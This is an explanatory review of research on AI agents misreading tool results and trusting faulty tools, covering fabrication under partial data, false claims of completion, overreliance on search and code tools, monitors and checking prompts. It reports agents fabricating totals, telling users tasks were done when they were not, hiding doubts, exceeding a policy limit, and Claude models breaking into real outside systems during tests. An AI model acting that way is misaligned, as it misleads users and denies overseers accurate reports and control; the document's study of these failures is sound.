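An agent misreads a tool's result when it draws the wrong conclusion from one that is accurate or visibly incomplete. For example, an agent that takes the order total, €61.00, for the price of the lamp has misread an accurate record. If the record had shown a wrong price, the agent would have believed a false result, which is a different mistake and needs different safeguards. Misreading also differs from ignoring a result, which *ToolFailBench* counts separately.

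Some cases are borderline, such as when a tool returns a table that stops halfway with no sign that rows are missing. The rows it contains are correct, so the agent can discover the gap only by noticing that the table looks too short or by checking elsewhere.

### Common misreadings

An empty result means only that a search found nothing, but an agent can easily take it to mean that the thing doesn't exist. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026), an agent looked for clinical trials that violated a US reporting law. It searched the registry for "FDAAA 801 violations" instead of the expected "FDAAA 801" and got no results. An agent in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) handled the same problem well. It looked up a customer's support tickets by her email address and got an empty list, because the system files tickets under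 numeric IDs. It then searched by number and found the ticket.

How strongly an empty result suggests that something doesn't exist depends on how often the search misses things that do. Suppose 95 of every 100 customers who write to a shop about an order really have one, and a search by email address misses one order in ten because the customer used a different address. Of 100 searches, on average, 5 will come back empty because there is no order and 9.5 because the search missed it. The customer has an order in about two thirds of the cases where the search comes back empty, so an agent that then replies "you have no order with us" will usually be wrong.

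An agent can also mistake a preview for the whole table. EMDB, a database of molecular structures, has more than 61,000 entries, but a search returns at most 1,000 of them. An agent that reports the number of entries it received as the total will be wrong whenever more than 1,000 match.

A tool can also report a failure inside a successful response. The payments API might accept the refund request and return a normal reply that reads "refund: none; reason: card expired". Because the call itself succeeded, the harness doesn't flag the result as an error. An agent that checks only whether the call succeeded will tell the customer that her money is on its way.

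Web pages go out of date. If the carrier last updated its tracking page on 9 November, the page will still read "in transit" on the 20th, and an agent that overlooks the date will conclude that the lamp never arrived. Agents also misread units and scales. One agent in Singh and colleagues' tests mistook a genetics tool's score of 500 for a raw count. The tool defines the score as −10 log₁₀ *q*, where *q* measures how likely a finding is to be a false alarm, so 500 means *q* = 10⁻⁵⁰.

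Tool results can also contain evidence about the agent's own situation. In its September 2026 report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic describes Claude models that broke into real outside systems during tests whose instructions presented everything as a simulation. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

The last common misreading is to assume that a task is done because the tool call has completed. If `issue_refund` returns "accepted", the payments API may only have queued the refund.

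### False answers from partial data

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) measured how agents respond when a tool goes wrong. Their agents had eight tools for handling files, running shell commands, querying databases, fetching web data and doing calculations. The files and databases were real and stored on a test machine. Each of the 30 tasks had a known answer and a second way to reach it if the first was blocked.

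The researchers made one call in each run fail in one of nine ways. Some faults, such as a timeout, cleared half the time on a retry. Others, such as a refused permission or a truncated table, came back every time. A separate model compared the final answer with the true one and sorted the runs into three groups. In a *fabrication*, the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported value. In an *honest failure*, it reported that it couldn't get the data or gave no result. Over 2,100 runs, the outcomes in per cent were:

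| Model | Correct | Honest failure | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6 | 26.9 | 5.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9 | 18.1 | 19.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0 | 48.4 | 18.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9 | 55.2 | 25.9 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often, so a model that can recover from failure isn't necessarily honest about it. None of the four models is among the strongest current ones.

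The kind of fault also mattered. Here are six of the nine, averaged over the models:

| Fault | Correct | Honest failure | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5 | 22.2 | 38.3 |
| Malformed output | 55.6 | 28.1 | 16.4 |
| Permission denied | 6.6 | 78.1 | 15.3 |
| Timeout | 60.0 | 25.3 | 14.7 |
| Login required | 33.3 | 53.4 | 13.2 |
| Database locked | 55.3 | 38.6 | 6.1 |

In one run with partial data, the agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The true figure was 48,750. The agent was wrong to say that its total covered all rows, but "fabrication" is a harsh word for this, since its arithmetic was right and every number came from the tool.

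In Kaynar and colleagues' data, the type of fault accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in fabrication between runs, and the model for about 4 per cent. This fits their conclusion that the fault determines how an agent fails more than the model does, but neither explains much of the variation. Apart from partial data, most of the faults produced fabrication at similar rates. A refused permission led to fabrication about as often as a timeout did, and it produced so many honest failures mainly because agents hardly ever found a way round it.

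A follow-up experiment confirms that partial data itself leads agents to fabricate more often. The researchers kept the failing call the same and changed only the reply. Agents fabricated in 35.2 per cent of runs with partial data, 19.8 per cent with a valid but empty result, and 16.0 per cent with a message that the data was unavailable. Between partial data and that message, DeepSeek-V4's rate fell from 25 per cent to zero, while Llama-3.1-8B's fell only from 37 to 33 per cent.

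The researchers call the mechanism *silent ingestion*: the agent accepts faulty data when it first arrives and bases its answer on it. Among runs with persistent faults, 7.0 per cent of those in which the agent retried a visibly failing call three or more times ended in fabrication, compared with 20.7 per cent of those with at most one retry. This counts against the alternative explanation that agents retry, get confused and invent something under pressure. Part of the difference, however, comes from how the researchers counted, because a truncated table never fails visibly and so always falls in the low-retry group. They therefore looked separately at runs with partial or malformed data. In 91 per cent of these, the agent repeated the affected call at most once, and 27.8 per cent of those runs ended in fabrication.

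This shows that agents seldom questioned the data. A second call would have returned the same damaged table because the fault persisted, so the agent would have had to look for another source.

The 38.3 per cent figure is probably too low for data that was really damaged, because the partial-data fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it was applied, for example when the result had only one row. The figure may also include results that were false rather than incomplete, since the fault could rescale numbers in replies from the web server.

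### Adding checks

When the researchers stopped the agents from reasoning before they acted, fabrication with partial data rose from 38 to 52 per cent, presumably because an agent that writes out its thoughts sometimes notices that a table looks incomplete. Telling agents to report unavailable data and never make up a value worked less well. It reduced fabrication overall from 17.3 to 13.7 per cent but left it at 40 per cent with partial data, since an agent that believes it has all the rows has no reason to report that any are missing.

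Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor, in which a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, watches the agent after an error and can send it corrections. Before the agent submits an answer, the monitor applies four checks:

1. Code looks for the answer's main values in the tool results and objects if none of them appears there.
2. If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to restate it.
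3. For sums, averages and counts, code repeats the calculation from the retrieved rows. This happens before any objection under the first check, since a correct total may not appear in any single result.
4. A language model checks whether the answer addresses the question.

The agent can revise its answer once after an objection. An earlier version of the check only asked a language model whether the answer was made up. Of its 118 objections, 46 were to wrong answers and 39 to correct ones. The final version raised the share of runs with correct answers from 45.6 to 56.3 per cent and cut fabrication from 17.3 to 10.8 per cent. It made an average of 6.4 extra model calls per run, while the agent took 11 steps.

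With partial data, the monitor reduced fabrication only from 38.3 to 32.1 per cent. Comparing an answer with the tool results can catch invented values but not missing rows. The sum of 32,000 would pass the third check because it is the correct total of the rows the agent received. In most of these runs, the step-by-step supervision also never started, because there was no error to trigger it.

### Claims of completion

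At the end of a task, the agent has to read the results together and decide whether the work is finished. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a traveller who asks for a quiet hotel room. The agent checks the reservation and says it has added the request, but the booking's special-requests field is still empty.

ThinkingBox is a test environment for catching such cases. Its benchmark has 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm, with a language model playing the user. Li and colleagues ran each model 20 times on every task, starting from the same records each time, and then compared the database with the correct final state. The agent may take any steps to get there, but a wrong, missing or extra change fails the run. In 30 tasks, the final reply must also meet conditions such as making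 clear that a room preference isn't guaranteed.

Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5 per cent of runs and passed 241 of the 507 tasks on all 20 attempts. GPT-5.4 passed 65.4 per cent of runs, but only 128 tasks on every attempt. Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* reports that the newer Claude Opus 5.5 passed 67.2 per cent of runs and also passed 241 tasks on every attempt.

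To see how many failures would be visible without the database, Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by twelve models:

| What the run looked like | Share of failed runs (per cent) |
|---|---|
| The agent marked the task as done and asked no question | 84.9 |
| It had also called a tool that changes records | 80.9 |
| In addition, its last tool result contained no explicit error | 67.2 |

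The database held a wrong value in 77.6 per cent of the failures, lacked a required change in 25.4 per cent, and contained a change it shouldn't have in 43.3 per cent.

The twelve models passed 41,827 runs in total. Even if all of those met all three conditions in the table, at least 56 per cent of the runs that met the conditions had failed. The proportion would be lower for a stronger set of models. The conditions also don't cover what the final message said, so some agents may have ended by admitting what they couldn't do.

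Li and colleagues gave each failure one main label. On average, 79.9 per cent were labelled tool usage failures, meaning that the agent met an error, an unmet precondition or a failed lookup and didn't recover. They tested for this label first, so it also includes runs with other faults. Two thirds of the failed runs showed no error in the last tool result, so the problem must often have occurred earlier, and the agent made more calls after it.

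In one case, a bank employee with read-only access to an admin panel asked for permission to edit. The agent tried to grant it and received the error "Employee already has access to this application". The correct procedure was to remove the old access, grant the new level, check it and record the change in a ticket. The agent did none of this but told the employee, "I've updated your access accordingly." The error was accurate, because the employee already had read-only access, but the agent may have taken it to mean that there was nothing left to do.

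An agent can also read a value correctly and miss what follows from it. An insurance customer asked for more time to pay a bill. The agent looked up her history, which showed two payment arrangements in the past twelve months, and copied that number into a support ticket. Two was the maximum for a customer of her class, but the agent granted a third, and every call ran without an error.

Agents that repair computer systems make similar claims. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, labelled the faults in 310 runs in which agents investigated outages. Incorrect verification was the best predictor of failure across the three models. The researchers write that agents "declare victory" without checking what had happened. This fault was 52 per cent more common in Gemini-3-Flash's failed runs than in its successful ones. The model often found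 the right signals but stopped before comparing them with other evidence.

The finding is a correlation, and the researchers classify incorrect verification inconsistently. They list it as a fatal fault in one place and a recoverable one in another, where they add that agents do check their work, but badly. They also found repeated steps in over 90 per cent of Kimi-K2's successful runs, because an agent may have to read the same measurement several times to see whether a repair worked.

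### Reading from a screen

An agent that works through a browser may have to read its results from screenshots. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports a test of 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agents saw only screenshots and acted with clicks and keystrokes, and a program checked the saved files item by item. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98 per cent.

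Most of the remaining errors were misreadings. Reading errors caused 48 to 100 per cent of the lost points in each of seven models that Artificial Analysis examined, while five leading models lost no points to clicking, typing or saving. Most of the points the top models lost were on two tasks that required following a drawn line. When the models worked on the same files with code instead of a browser, the top scores rose by 2 to 3 points and the cost fell by half or more. This suggests that it is better to give an agent the data directly where possible.

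The agents rarely knew that they had made a mistake. In 349 of 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent ended by reporting that the work was done, without mentioning any limitation. The prompt told agents to finish once they believed the work was complete, so these reports may have been sincere. Repeating the task would have exposed only some of the errors. For four models, 29 to 54 per cent of the losses came from items that the model got wrong on every attempt, so its wrong answers would often have agreed with one another.

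### Agent, wrapper or API

A result passes through several layers before it reaches the model, and each layer can drop information. One of these layers is often a wrapper, code that turns the API's reply into a tool result. Singh and colleagues looked for such losses in ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for AI agents. They counted a silent failure when the call appeared to succeed, the information was insufficient for the task, and nothing adequately disclosed this to the agent or user.

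A language model compared the documentation of the databases, APIs and wrappers to find possible failures, and an agent then ran test questions. Two researchers reviewed 198 test cases on 15 databases by hand and confirmed 91 failures. They traced 52 to the API and 25 to the wrapper. Agent misinterpretation was an issue in only five. One wrapper left out the quality scores of bacterial genomes, so an agent could not tell a good genome from a poor one. Another returned a success status and an empty list for clinical trials whose web page showed "No Results Posted".

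These proportions don't show how blame divides in general. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their search started from differences between websites, APIs and wrappers, so it was bound to find many faults there. The classification is also sometimes unclear, as one failure they filed under agent misinterpretation involved a field that the wrapper had omitted. Agents still shared responsibility. They generally told the user about refused access or an unavailable API, but they often didn't mention that results might be truncated, and so made confident claims based on partial lists.

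Tools and models can fail together, as happened in a working system at the company Funnel. Armin Catovic's *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (2026) describes a trial there that randomly assigned users' data questions to GLM-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.8. In two runs, GLM executed the same database query 113 and 254 times, and every call succeeded. In one of these runs, GLM was trying to get more data, but the tool could return only a 20-row preview. GLM identified the table as incomplete but did not infer that this tool would never supply the rest.

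Each model call took GLM less than half as long as Opus, but GLM's tasks took 14 per cent longer because it made an average of 19 tool calls, compared with 11 for Opus. Catovic blames much of this on the surrounding software, which had unclear tool descriptions, no guard against repeated calls, and saved instructions that named tables that didn't exist. Opus worked around most of these problems, so developers may not notice them until they change the model.

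### Results that show their limits

Many of these misreadings start with a result that leaves the agent to guess what is missing. Catovic recommends that tools distinguish previews from complete results, show clearly how to get the next page, and explain what a successful response means. A result in that spirit might include:

```json
{
  "rows_returned": 20,
  "rows_total": 1480,
  "complete": false,
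  "next_step": "This tool shows previews only. Use export_table for all rows.",
  "data_as_of": "2026-11-20T09:00"
}
```

The first three fields keep the agent from mistaking the preview for the whole table, the fourth would have shown GLM how to proceed, and the date shows whether a record is stale. An empty result could also include the exact search that produced it, so the agent can see that it searched for an email address among numbers. Singh and colleagues want wrappers to pass on such limits in machine-readable form, and agents to include them in the final answer. Neither they nor Catovic measured how much this would help.

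When the API doesn't provide a total, the agent can often get one by asking a database to count the rows or add up the column. The answer is a single row, and in Kaynar and colleagues' tests the partial-data fault could not damage a one-row result. The agent could also detect a truncated table by comparing the count with the number of rows it received.

To prevent false claims of completion, Sebin and colleagues recommend that software require evidence from a tool, such as a cleared alert, before an agent can finish. They didn't test this, but it fits the bank employee's case, where a second look at the access record would still have shown "read-only". In a benchmark, the check can compare the whole database with a known correct state. A deployed system has no such state for comparison, so the developer has to decide which records to inspect after each kind of action.

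The developer also has to decide what counts as correct. A check that tested only for the new due date would have passed the insurance customer's third extension. If the code includes the limit of two extensions, it can block the call before anything changes.

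## Trusting a tool that is wrong

Suppose the carrier's tracking page gives the lamp's delivery date as 12 October instead of 12 November. The refund agent reads the page correctly, counts 39 days and refuses the refund. A truncated table can also mislead an agent, by leading it to fabricate a total, but the data it shows are accurate, whereas this page is complete but wrong. This is a silent failure, in which a tool returns something well formed but false or incomplete. A loud failure comes with an explicit error. False data also differ from planted instructions, which are commands an attacker hides in a tool result to make the agent do something the user never asked for.

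### When trust is warranted

Trust in a tool is warranted when its answer is more likely to be right than the best answer the agent has without it, given everything the agent can know at the time. In the simplest case, the model alone is right with probability *p*, the tool is right with probability *q*, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the agent has to compare

$$P(\text{tool right, model wrong}) = q(1-p)$$

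$$P(\text{model right, tool wrong}) = p(1-q)$$

If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.95, these come to 0.095 and 0.045. The tool is about twice as likely to be right, so the agent should accept its answer. If *q* is only 0.7, they come to 0.07 and 0.27, and the agent should keep its own answer, which is nearly four times as likely to be right.

The comparison always favours whichever of the model and the tool is right more often. This holds even when their errors are related, for example because the model learned a false fact from the same web pages that the search engine returns. If *b* is the chance that both are right, the two quantities are *q* − *b* and *p* − *b*, so the first is larger exactly when *q* > *p*.

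But *p* and *q* must be the chances for the case at hand. A tracking page that is right 98 per cent of the time is still certainly wrong when it shows a delivery date before the order date. Similarly, a model that often gets recent news wrong may be almost certain to name the capital of France correctly.

A disagreement also makes a check more valuable. Suppose the model is right 90 per cent of the time (*p* = 0.9) and the tool 95 per cent (*q* = 0.95). The tool is then wrong 5 per cent of the time overall, but about 34 per cent of the time when it disagrees with the model, assuming that two wrong answers never match. If a mistake costs €38.50, a perfect check is worth €1.93 on average before the agent compares the answers, and about €13.28 if they differ.

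Researchers measure misplaced trust by making a tool return false values. The adoption rate is how often the agent's final answer uses the false value. A high rate doesn't prove overreliance, because agents use tools to learn things they don't know. An agent that doesn't know a share's price can only accept the tool's figure or decline to answer. The override rate is a better measure of overreliance because it is the adoption rate on questions that the model answers correctly without the tool.

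Even a high override rate doesn't prove misjudgement. If *p* is 0.9, *q* is 0.95 and the agent has no other clue, it should accept the tool's answer every time under the rule above, and its override rate would be 100 per cent. Overriding a right answer is a misjudgement only if the agent had some reason to prefer that answer, such as an implausible result from the tool or firm knowledge of the fact.

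### Fourteen models and three faulty tools

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, measured both rates for 14 models. They took the real output of three tools and changed only the content that mattered for the answer:

- *Web search*: the agent answered 418 factual questions, and a language model rewrote the search results to support a false answer. A plausible error was a real value that had once been correct or was easy to confuse with the right one, such as Olaf Scholz as Germany's current chancellor. Other runs used the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11", or an invented name.
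- *Sub-agent*: a second language model summarised documents for the agent. The researchers replaced a main claim in each summary with a false one or, in other runs, added a false claim.
- *Code executor*: the agent solved 300 calculations, each with a single operation. The software multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and in half of the problems it also reversed the sign. Other runs used factors of up to 101.

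The averages over the 14 models, in per cent, were:

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption, plausible error | Override, plausible error | Adoption, other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7 | 68.0 | 56.4 | 12.6 (unrelated), 36.9 (invented) |
| Sub-agent | 28.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 | 27.3 (added claim) |
| Code executor | 85.3 | 35.5 | 33.5 | 24.5 (larger error) |

The models did weigh the results to some extent. They accepted 56.3 per cent of the executor's false numbers when the sign was right, but only 14.7 per cent when it was reversed. They also accepted only 13.0 per cent of false sums, compared with 57.1 per cent of false logarithms, presumably because a sum is easier to check roughly without a tool.

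Some of their trust in the executor was reasonable. A working Python interpreter almost never gets a multiplication wrong, so even a model that is right 93 per cent of the time should normally believe it. The prompt also told the agent to use the tool. When the researchers gave six of the models the same false numbers as information from the user, the rate at which the models adopted them fell from 40.2 to 1.8 per cent. The same change made little difference for search results and summaries. Still, an agent could easily have exposed the executor's fault by asking for 2 + 2. The software changed every number in a problem by the same factor, so it would have returned something other than 4.

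The findings for the search engine are stronger evidence of overreliance. If the models had trusted it only because their own knowledge might be out of date, the override rate should have been much lower for facts that never change. But it was 53.9 per cent for those facts and 56.1 per cent for facts that change quickly. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after reading the altered search results.

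Resistance to one faulty tool didn't carry over to the others. Muse-Glimmer-30B's override rate was 4.7 per cent with the executor and 59.1 per cent with search. GPT-5.4-nano solved 93.6 per cent of the calculations alone, but the executor overrode its answer on 60.2 per cent of those.

Four frontier models answered 90 of the search questions, with one run each. Their adoption rates were 52.0 per cent for GPT-5.4, 59.3 for Claude Sonnet 5, 49.2 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 48.9 for Grok 4.6. Their override rates ranged from 33.3 to 40.0 per cent, with wide margins of error. Stronger models have since been released.

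The problem persisted in more realistic tasks. The override rate was 47.3 per cent on questions that require combining several facts from searches and 21.4 per cent on mathematical word problems. It reached 91.9 per cent when agents used a sub-agent's report to answer multiple-choice questions about long texts, but this figure is weak evidence of overreliance. Without the report, the models got 40.3 per cent of these four-option questions right, and random guessing gets at least two of three attempts right 16 per cent of the time. Many of the correct answers that the report displaced were probably lucky guesses, and an agent that hasn't read a text should trust a report on it over a guess.

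### Doubts that don't reach the user

An agent may show signs of doubting a false result and still accept it. Most models made more tool calls when the results were false, especially with the executor. Yang, Song and colleagues also had a language model examine the reasoning that led up to the final answer in runs where the agent adopted the false value. Qwen3-30B-Thinking mentioned a conflict in its reasoning in 312 of 355 such runs with the executor and wrote down the correct value in 259 of them. It gave the false number as its final answer every time and never warned the user.

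The judge also counted remarks about rounding and formatting as conflicts, so not all of the 312 were doubts about the number itself. Between 4 and 15 per cent of the GPT models' runs included a mention of a conflict, but OpenAI provides only summaries of the models' reasoning, which may leave such remarks out.

Across search and the executor, 4.2 per cent of answers with a false value included a warning. Most of the warnings came from Muse-Glimmer-30B, which included one in about half of its search answers. The rate for the other models was 1.5 per cent. The prompt required the agent to end with a short answer in a fixed format, but the agent could still give a warning before it.

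Cheng and colleagues found a similar gap between needing a tool and calling it. In both cases, the model produced usable information that had little effect on what it did.

### How often agents notice

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured whether agents noticed a failed tool call separately from what they did next. Six models ran 1,920 trials on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments, such as a file system, a travel-booking service and a stock-trading platform. In most trials, one call failed, either loudly (a timeout, a missing tool or a renamed input) or silently (such as a number that was off by 20 to 60 per cent or a list with an item missing). A language model then judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

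Agents reported a problem in 91.3 per cent of trials with a loud failure and 58.8 per cent with a silent one. They also reported problems in 26.8 per cent of trials where nothing had gone wrong. If they raise false alarms equally often when a value is false, they detected only about 44 per cent of the silent failures. Agents reported the three kinds of loud failure at nearly identical rates, although each requires a different response, so the error message seems to matter more than the nature of the fault.

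These rates depend on what agents write, so an agent that had doubts but didn't mention them counted as not noticing. Qwen3-30B-Thinking would also have counted as not noticing if it had kept its doubts to its reasoning.

Models noticed false values even less often in *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark gives a model the record of a partly completed e-commerce job and lets it finish. One value in the record is correct, false but plausible, or replaced by an explicit error. Ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, completed 72 to 83 per cent of the jobs with the correct value, 51 to 56 per cent with the error and 28 to 40 per cent with the false value. They noticed the false value in only 21 to 34 per cent of runs. These rates are lower than Kraishan's figure partly because *RITE* counts an agent as noticing only if it also acts on the problem.

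In *RITE*, the agent could always get the right value by calling the original tool again. When it noticed the problem, it succeeded in 65.5 per cent of the runs where it repeated that call and 38.7 per cent of those where it didn't. Finding the right value doesn't guarantee success. One agent recovered the correct times of some comments on a live broadcast, but then changed its definition of the opening period and picked the wrong comment.

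### When no tool would be better

A false result can do more harm than having no result at all. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, compared three versions of the same agent. The instructions and available actions were the same, but the tool returned accurate evidence, misleading evidence or none. The scores out of 100 measure how closely the answer's words match the correct answer for the first two rows, and accuracy for the others:

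| Task and model | Accurate evidence | No evidence | Misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| Wikipedia questions, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Fact checking, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Word problems with a calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

From such scores one can work out how often a tool may mislead before the agent would do better without it. If *C*, *N* and *M* are the scores with accurate, no and misleading evidence, the break-even share of tasks with misleading evidence is

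$$f = \frac{C - N}{C - M}$$

On the Wikipedia questions, this is 56 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and 21 per cent for GPT-4o. GPT-4o, the stronger model, can tolerate a misleading tool less often because it can answer more of the questions correctly without searching, so it gains less from the tool.

Misplaced trust explains only part of the fall in the scores. On the Wikipedia questions, the misleading evidence was paragraphs from the wrong pages. GPT-4o used an average of 7.8 of its 8 permitted steps on these questions, which suggests that it kept searching for something useful instead of believing what it read. If so, its mistake was failing to give up on the tool and answer from memory. When Qwen2.5-7B received pages on a related topic, which are harder to dismiss, it scored 9.5, still well below its score without evidence. When the first search was misleading but later ones were accurate,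 it scored 39.1. A single false result therefore does limited damage if the agent can find better evidence afterwards.

The researchers also tried to filter out misleading results with software that ran each search twice and withheld the results if they differed too much. For Qwen2.5-7B, the filter blocked every misleading result. Yet when 70 per cent of results were misleading, that model's score rose by only 5.9 points, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell by 4.8. The filter raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate by about 27 percentage points on questions the model could answer from memory, but made almost no difference on the others, because the model had nothing better to fall back on when a false result was rejected.

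### Whether stronger models trust less

*When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026) reports that stronger models defer to tools more. In the study, agents sorted scientific papers into 40 subject areas using a graph neural network, a model that makes predictions from the links between items, here citations. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the agent with 1.5 billion parameters gave the same answer as the network in 60 per cent of cases, the one with 3 billion in 97 per cent and the one with 7 billion in 98 per cent.

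Most of this deference was warranted. The researchers divided the papers into three groups by how many of their linked papers were in the same subject area. The network was right on 30, 44 and 71 per cent of the papers in each group, while the 7-billion-parameter model alone was right on 16, 20 and 42 per cent. Because *q* was above *p* in every group, an agent with no further evidence should accept every prediction. Two models from other families, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, agreed with the network only 53 and 60 per cent of the time, and departing from its predictions made them less accurate than the network.

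Wang and Vemuri argue that the agent lost accuracy by deferring to the network, because better answers were available. In the group with the most similar neighbours, an agent that looked up the subject areas of linked papers was right 81 per cent of the time. But that was a separate agent with a different tool. The agent that used the network couldn't look up subject areas, so the comparison shows what better tools could achieve rather than what this agent overlooked. It did have a tool that returned a warning score for doubtful predictions, but in 83 per cent of cases it made only one call, so it rarely consulted the score. This is better evidence that it accepted predictions without question.

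Other experiments suggest the opposite. In the tests by Yang, Song and colleagues, larger models generally adopted fewer false values, though not with every tool. Letting Qwen3-235B reason before answering reduced its override rate from 66.4 to 44.1 per cent with search and from 34.0 to 17.0 per cent with the executor, but made little difference with the sub-agent. In *RITE*, the two closed frontier models kept 52 per cent of their normal success rate when a value was false, compared with 39 per cent for the open models.

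Kraishan, by contrast, found that reasoning models noticed failures 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models changed their next action 10.4 points more often and recovered about equally often. They may comment less on failures in their visible messages because they do much of their thinking elsewhere. The comparison rests on only three pairs of models. Wang and Vemuri also cite work that links stronger reasoning to more tool hallucination.

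Some of the experiments measure how often an agent agrees with a tool that is usually right, which is weak evidence of how it treats an answer it has reason to doubt. The evidence suggests that larger models and those that reason first handle doubtful answers better, but even the frontier models abandoned a third or more of their correct answers when shown false search results.

### Why a checking prompt helps in one study and not another

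The simplest remedy is to tell the agent that its tools can be wrong. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), an early study of silent tool errors, gave models a broken calculator and found that they often copied its output and made up a justification. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step, a short warning that the tool could make mistakes, with an instruction to verify its output, raised accuracy from 46 to 81 per cent. GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 86 to 89 per cent. Larger models were better at recognising wrong outputs, even for some sums they couldn't solve.

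Yang, Song and colleagues tried three instructions on six models:

- *Compare*: compare the tool's result with what you already know and with the constraints of the task.
- *Verify*: if the result conflicts with these, make one substantially different check.
- *Disclose*: if the evidence conflicts, tell the user about the competing claims.

The table gives accuracy when the tool was right and adoption when it was wrong, in per cent:

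| Tool and measure | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, adoption | 75.4 | 67.6 | 70.0 | 72.0 |
| Search, accuracy | 94.2 | 90.9 | 94.2 | 93.3 |
| Sub-agent, adoption | 39.0 | 29.3 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| Sub-agent, accuracy | 68.1 | 63.7 | 69.9 | 66.4 |
| Executor, adoption | 40.2 | 31.2 | 30.4 | 38.6 |
| Executor, accuracy | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

Comparing reduced adoption of wrong results most with search and the sub-agent, but it also made agents reject some correct results, which verifying did not. Disclosing conflicts hardly changed adoption, although an instruction to report them can succeed even if the agent's answer stays the same.

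Kraishan instructed agents to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. The instruction had no measurable effect, as agents noticed 60.6 per cent of silent failures without it and 59.6 per cent with it.

The outcomes probably differed partly because the verification instruction specified an action, such as a new search from a different angle, while Kraishan's only asked for a check. Another likely reason is that Yang, Song and colleagues' models could often answer the question themselves and so had something to compare the results with, while Kraishan's agents knew only what the tools returned about their simulated files and accounts. An agent that has never seen the correct account balance will find it hard to recognise a wrong one. Kraishan also suggests that a general instruction becomes less effective when the agent is in the middle of a longer plan, whereas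 Sun, Min and colleagues' models had only a single output to judge.

The results may also conflict less than they appear to. Kraishan tested the instruction on one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with and without reasoning. A null result for one model is unsurprising, because the effect of the verification instruction varied widely in the other study. It cut GPT-5.4-nano's adoption of the executor's errors by 29 percentage points, raised Qwen3-30B's adoption of the sub-agent's errors by about 7 points, and left Gemma-4-31B's adoption of errors almost unchanged with all three tools.

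The outcome measures also differ, which matters because one can improve without much change in another. *RITE*'s State Checker requires the agent to consider, before using any result, whether it is trustworthy and needs checking. The three models that used the State Checker noticed more false values and repeated the original call more often, but their success rates rose only modestly, and Claude Opus 4.8's didn't rise at all. So an instruction can help agents notice false values even in longer tasks, but they may still fail to use what they find.

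A check must also be independent of the fault it is meant to catch. In Yang, Song and colleagues' search test, every new query returned the same false value, so a second search seemed to confirm the first. Similarly, the executor distorted a second program's result by the same factor as the first program's. The agent could discover the error only from its own knowledge, a rough calculation or a test with a known answer. The verification instruction might have helped more if the agent had had a second, independent source.

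### Labels, training and internal signals

The provider of a tool could label its results as more or less reliable. Yang, Song and colleagues added such labels to the false search results and told the agents to take them into account. Average adoption of these results was 75.4 per cent without labels, 74.9 per cent with the label "high" and 70.3 per cent with "low". With a numerical reliability of 0.10, it was 71.5 per cent. Taken literally, 0.10 means a result is nine times as likely to be wrong as right, so an agent that knows the answer should nearly always keep its own. However, all the results in a run had the same label, so the agent could never turn to a better-rated source. Labels had no clear effect when the instructions didn't mention them. They also require the provider to know which results are doubtful, and the carrier presumably doesn't know that its tracking page is wrong.

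The researchers then tried training three models on search tasks. Two versions used supervised fine-tuning, one on successful trajectories with correct results only and one that added 64 trajectories in which the agent resisted a false result. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other, which here meant resisting over adopting. The last method was GRPO, with a reward for correct answers. The changes, in percentage points, were:

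| Training | Qwen3-30B: adoption | Qwen3-30B: accuracy | GPT-OSS-20B: adoption | GPT-OSS-20B: accuracy | Gemma-4-31B: adoption | Gemma-4-31B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | −1.2 | −1.2 | +12.1 | −11.0 | −6.1 | −7.2 |
| SFT with resistance | −4.5 | −2.2 | +9.7 | −8.9 | +4.4 | −3.6 |
| DPO | −4.8 | −1.7 | −1.4 | −0.7 | −1.1 | −0.2 |
| GRPO | −2.5 | −0.7 | +2.4 | +0.2 | +0.8 | 0.0 |

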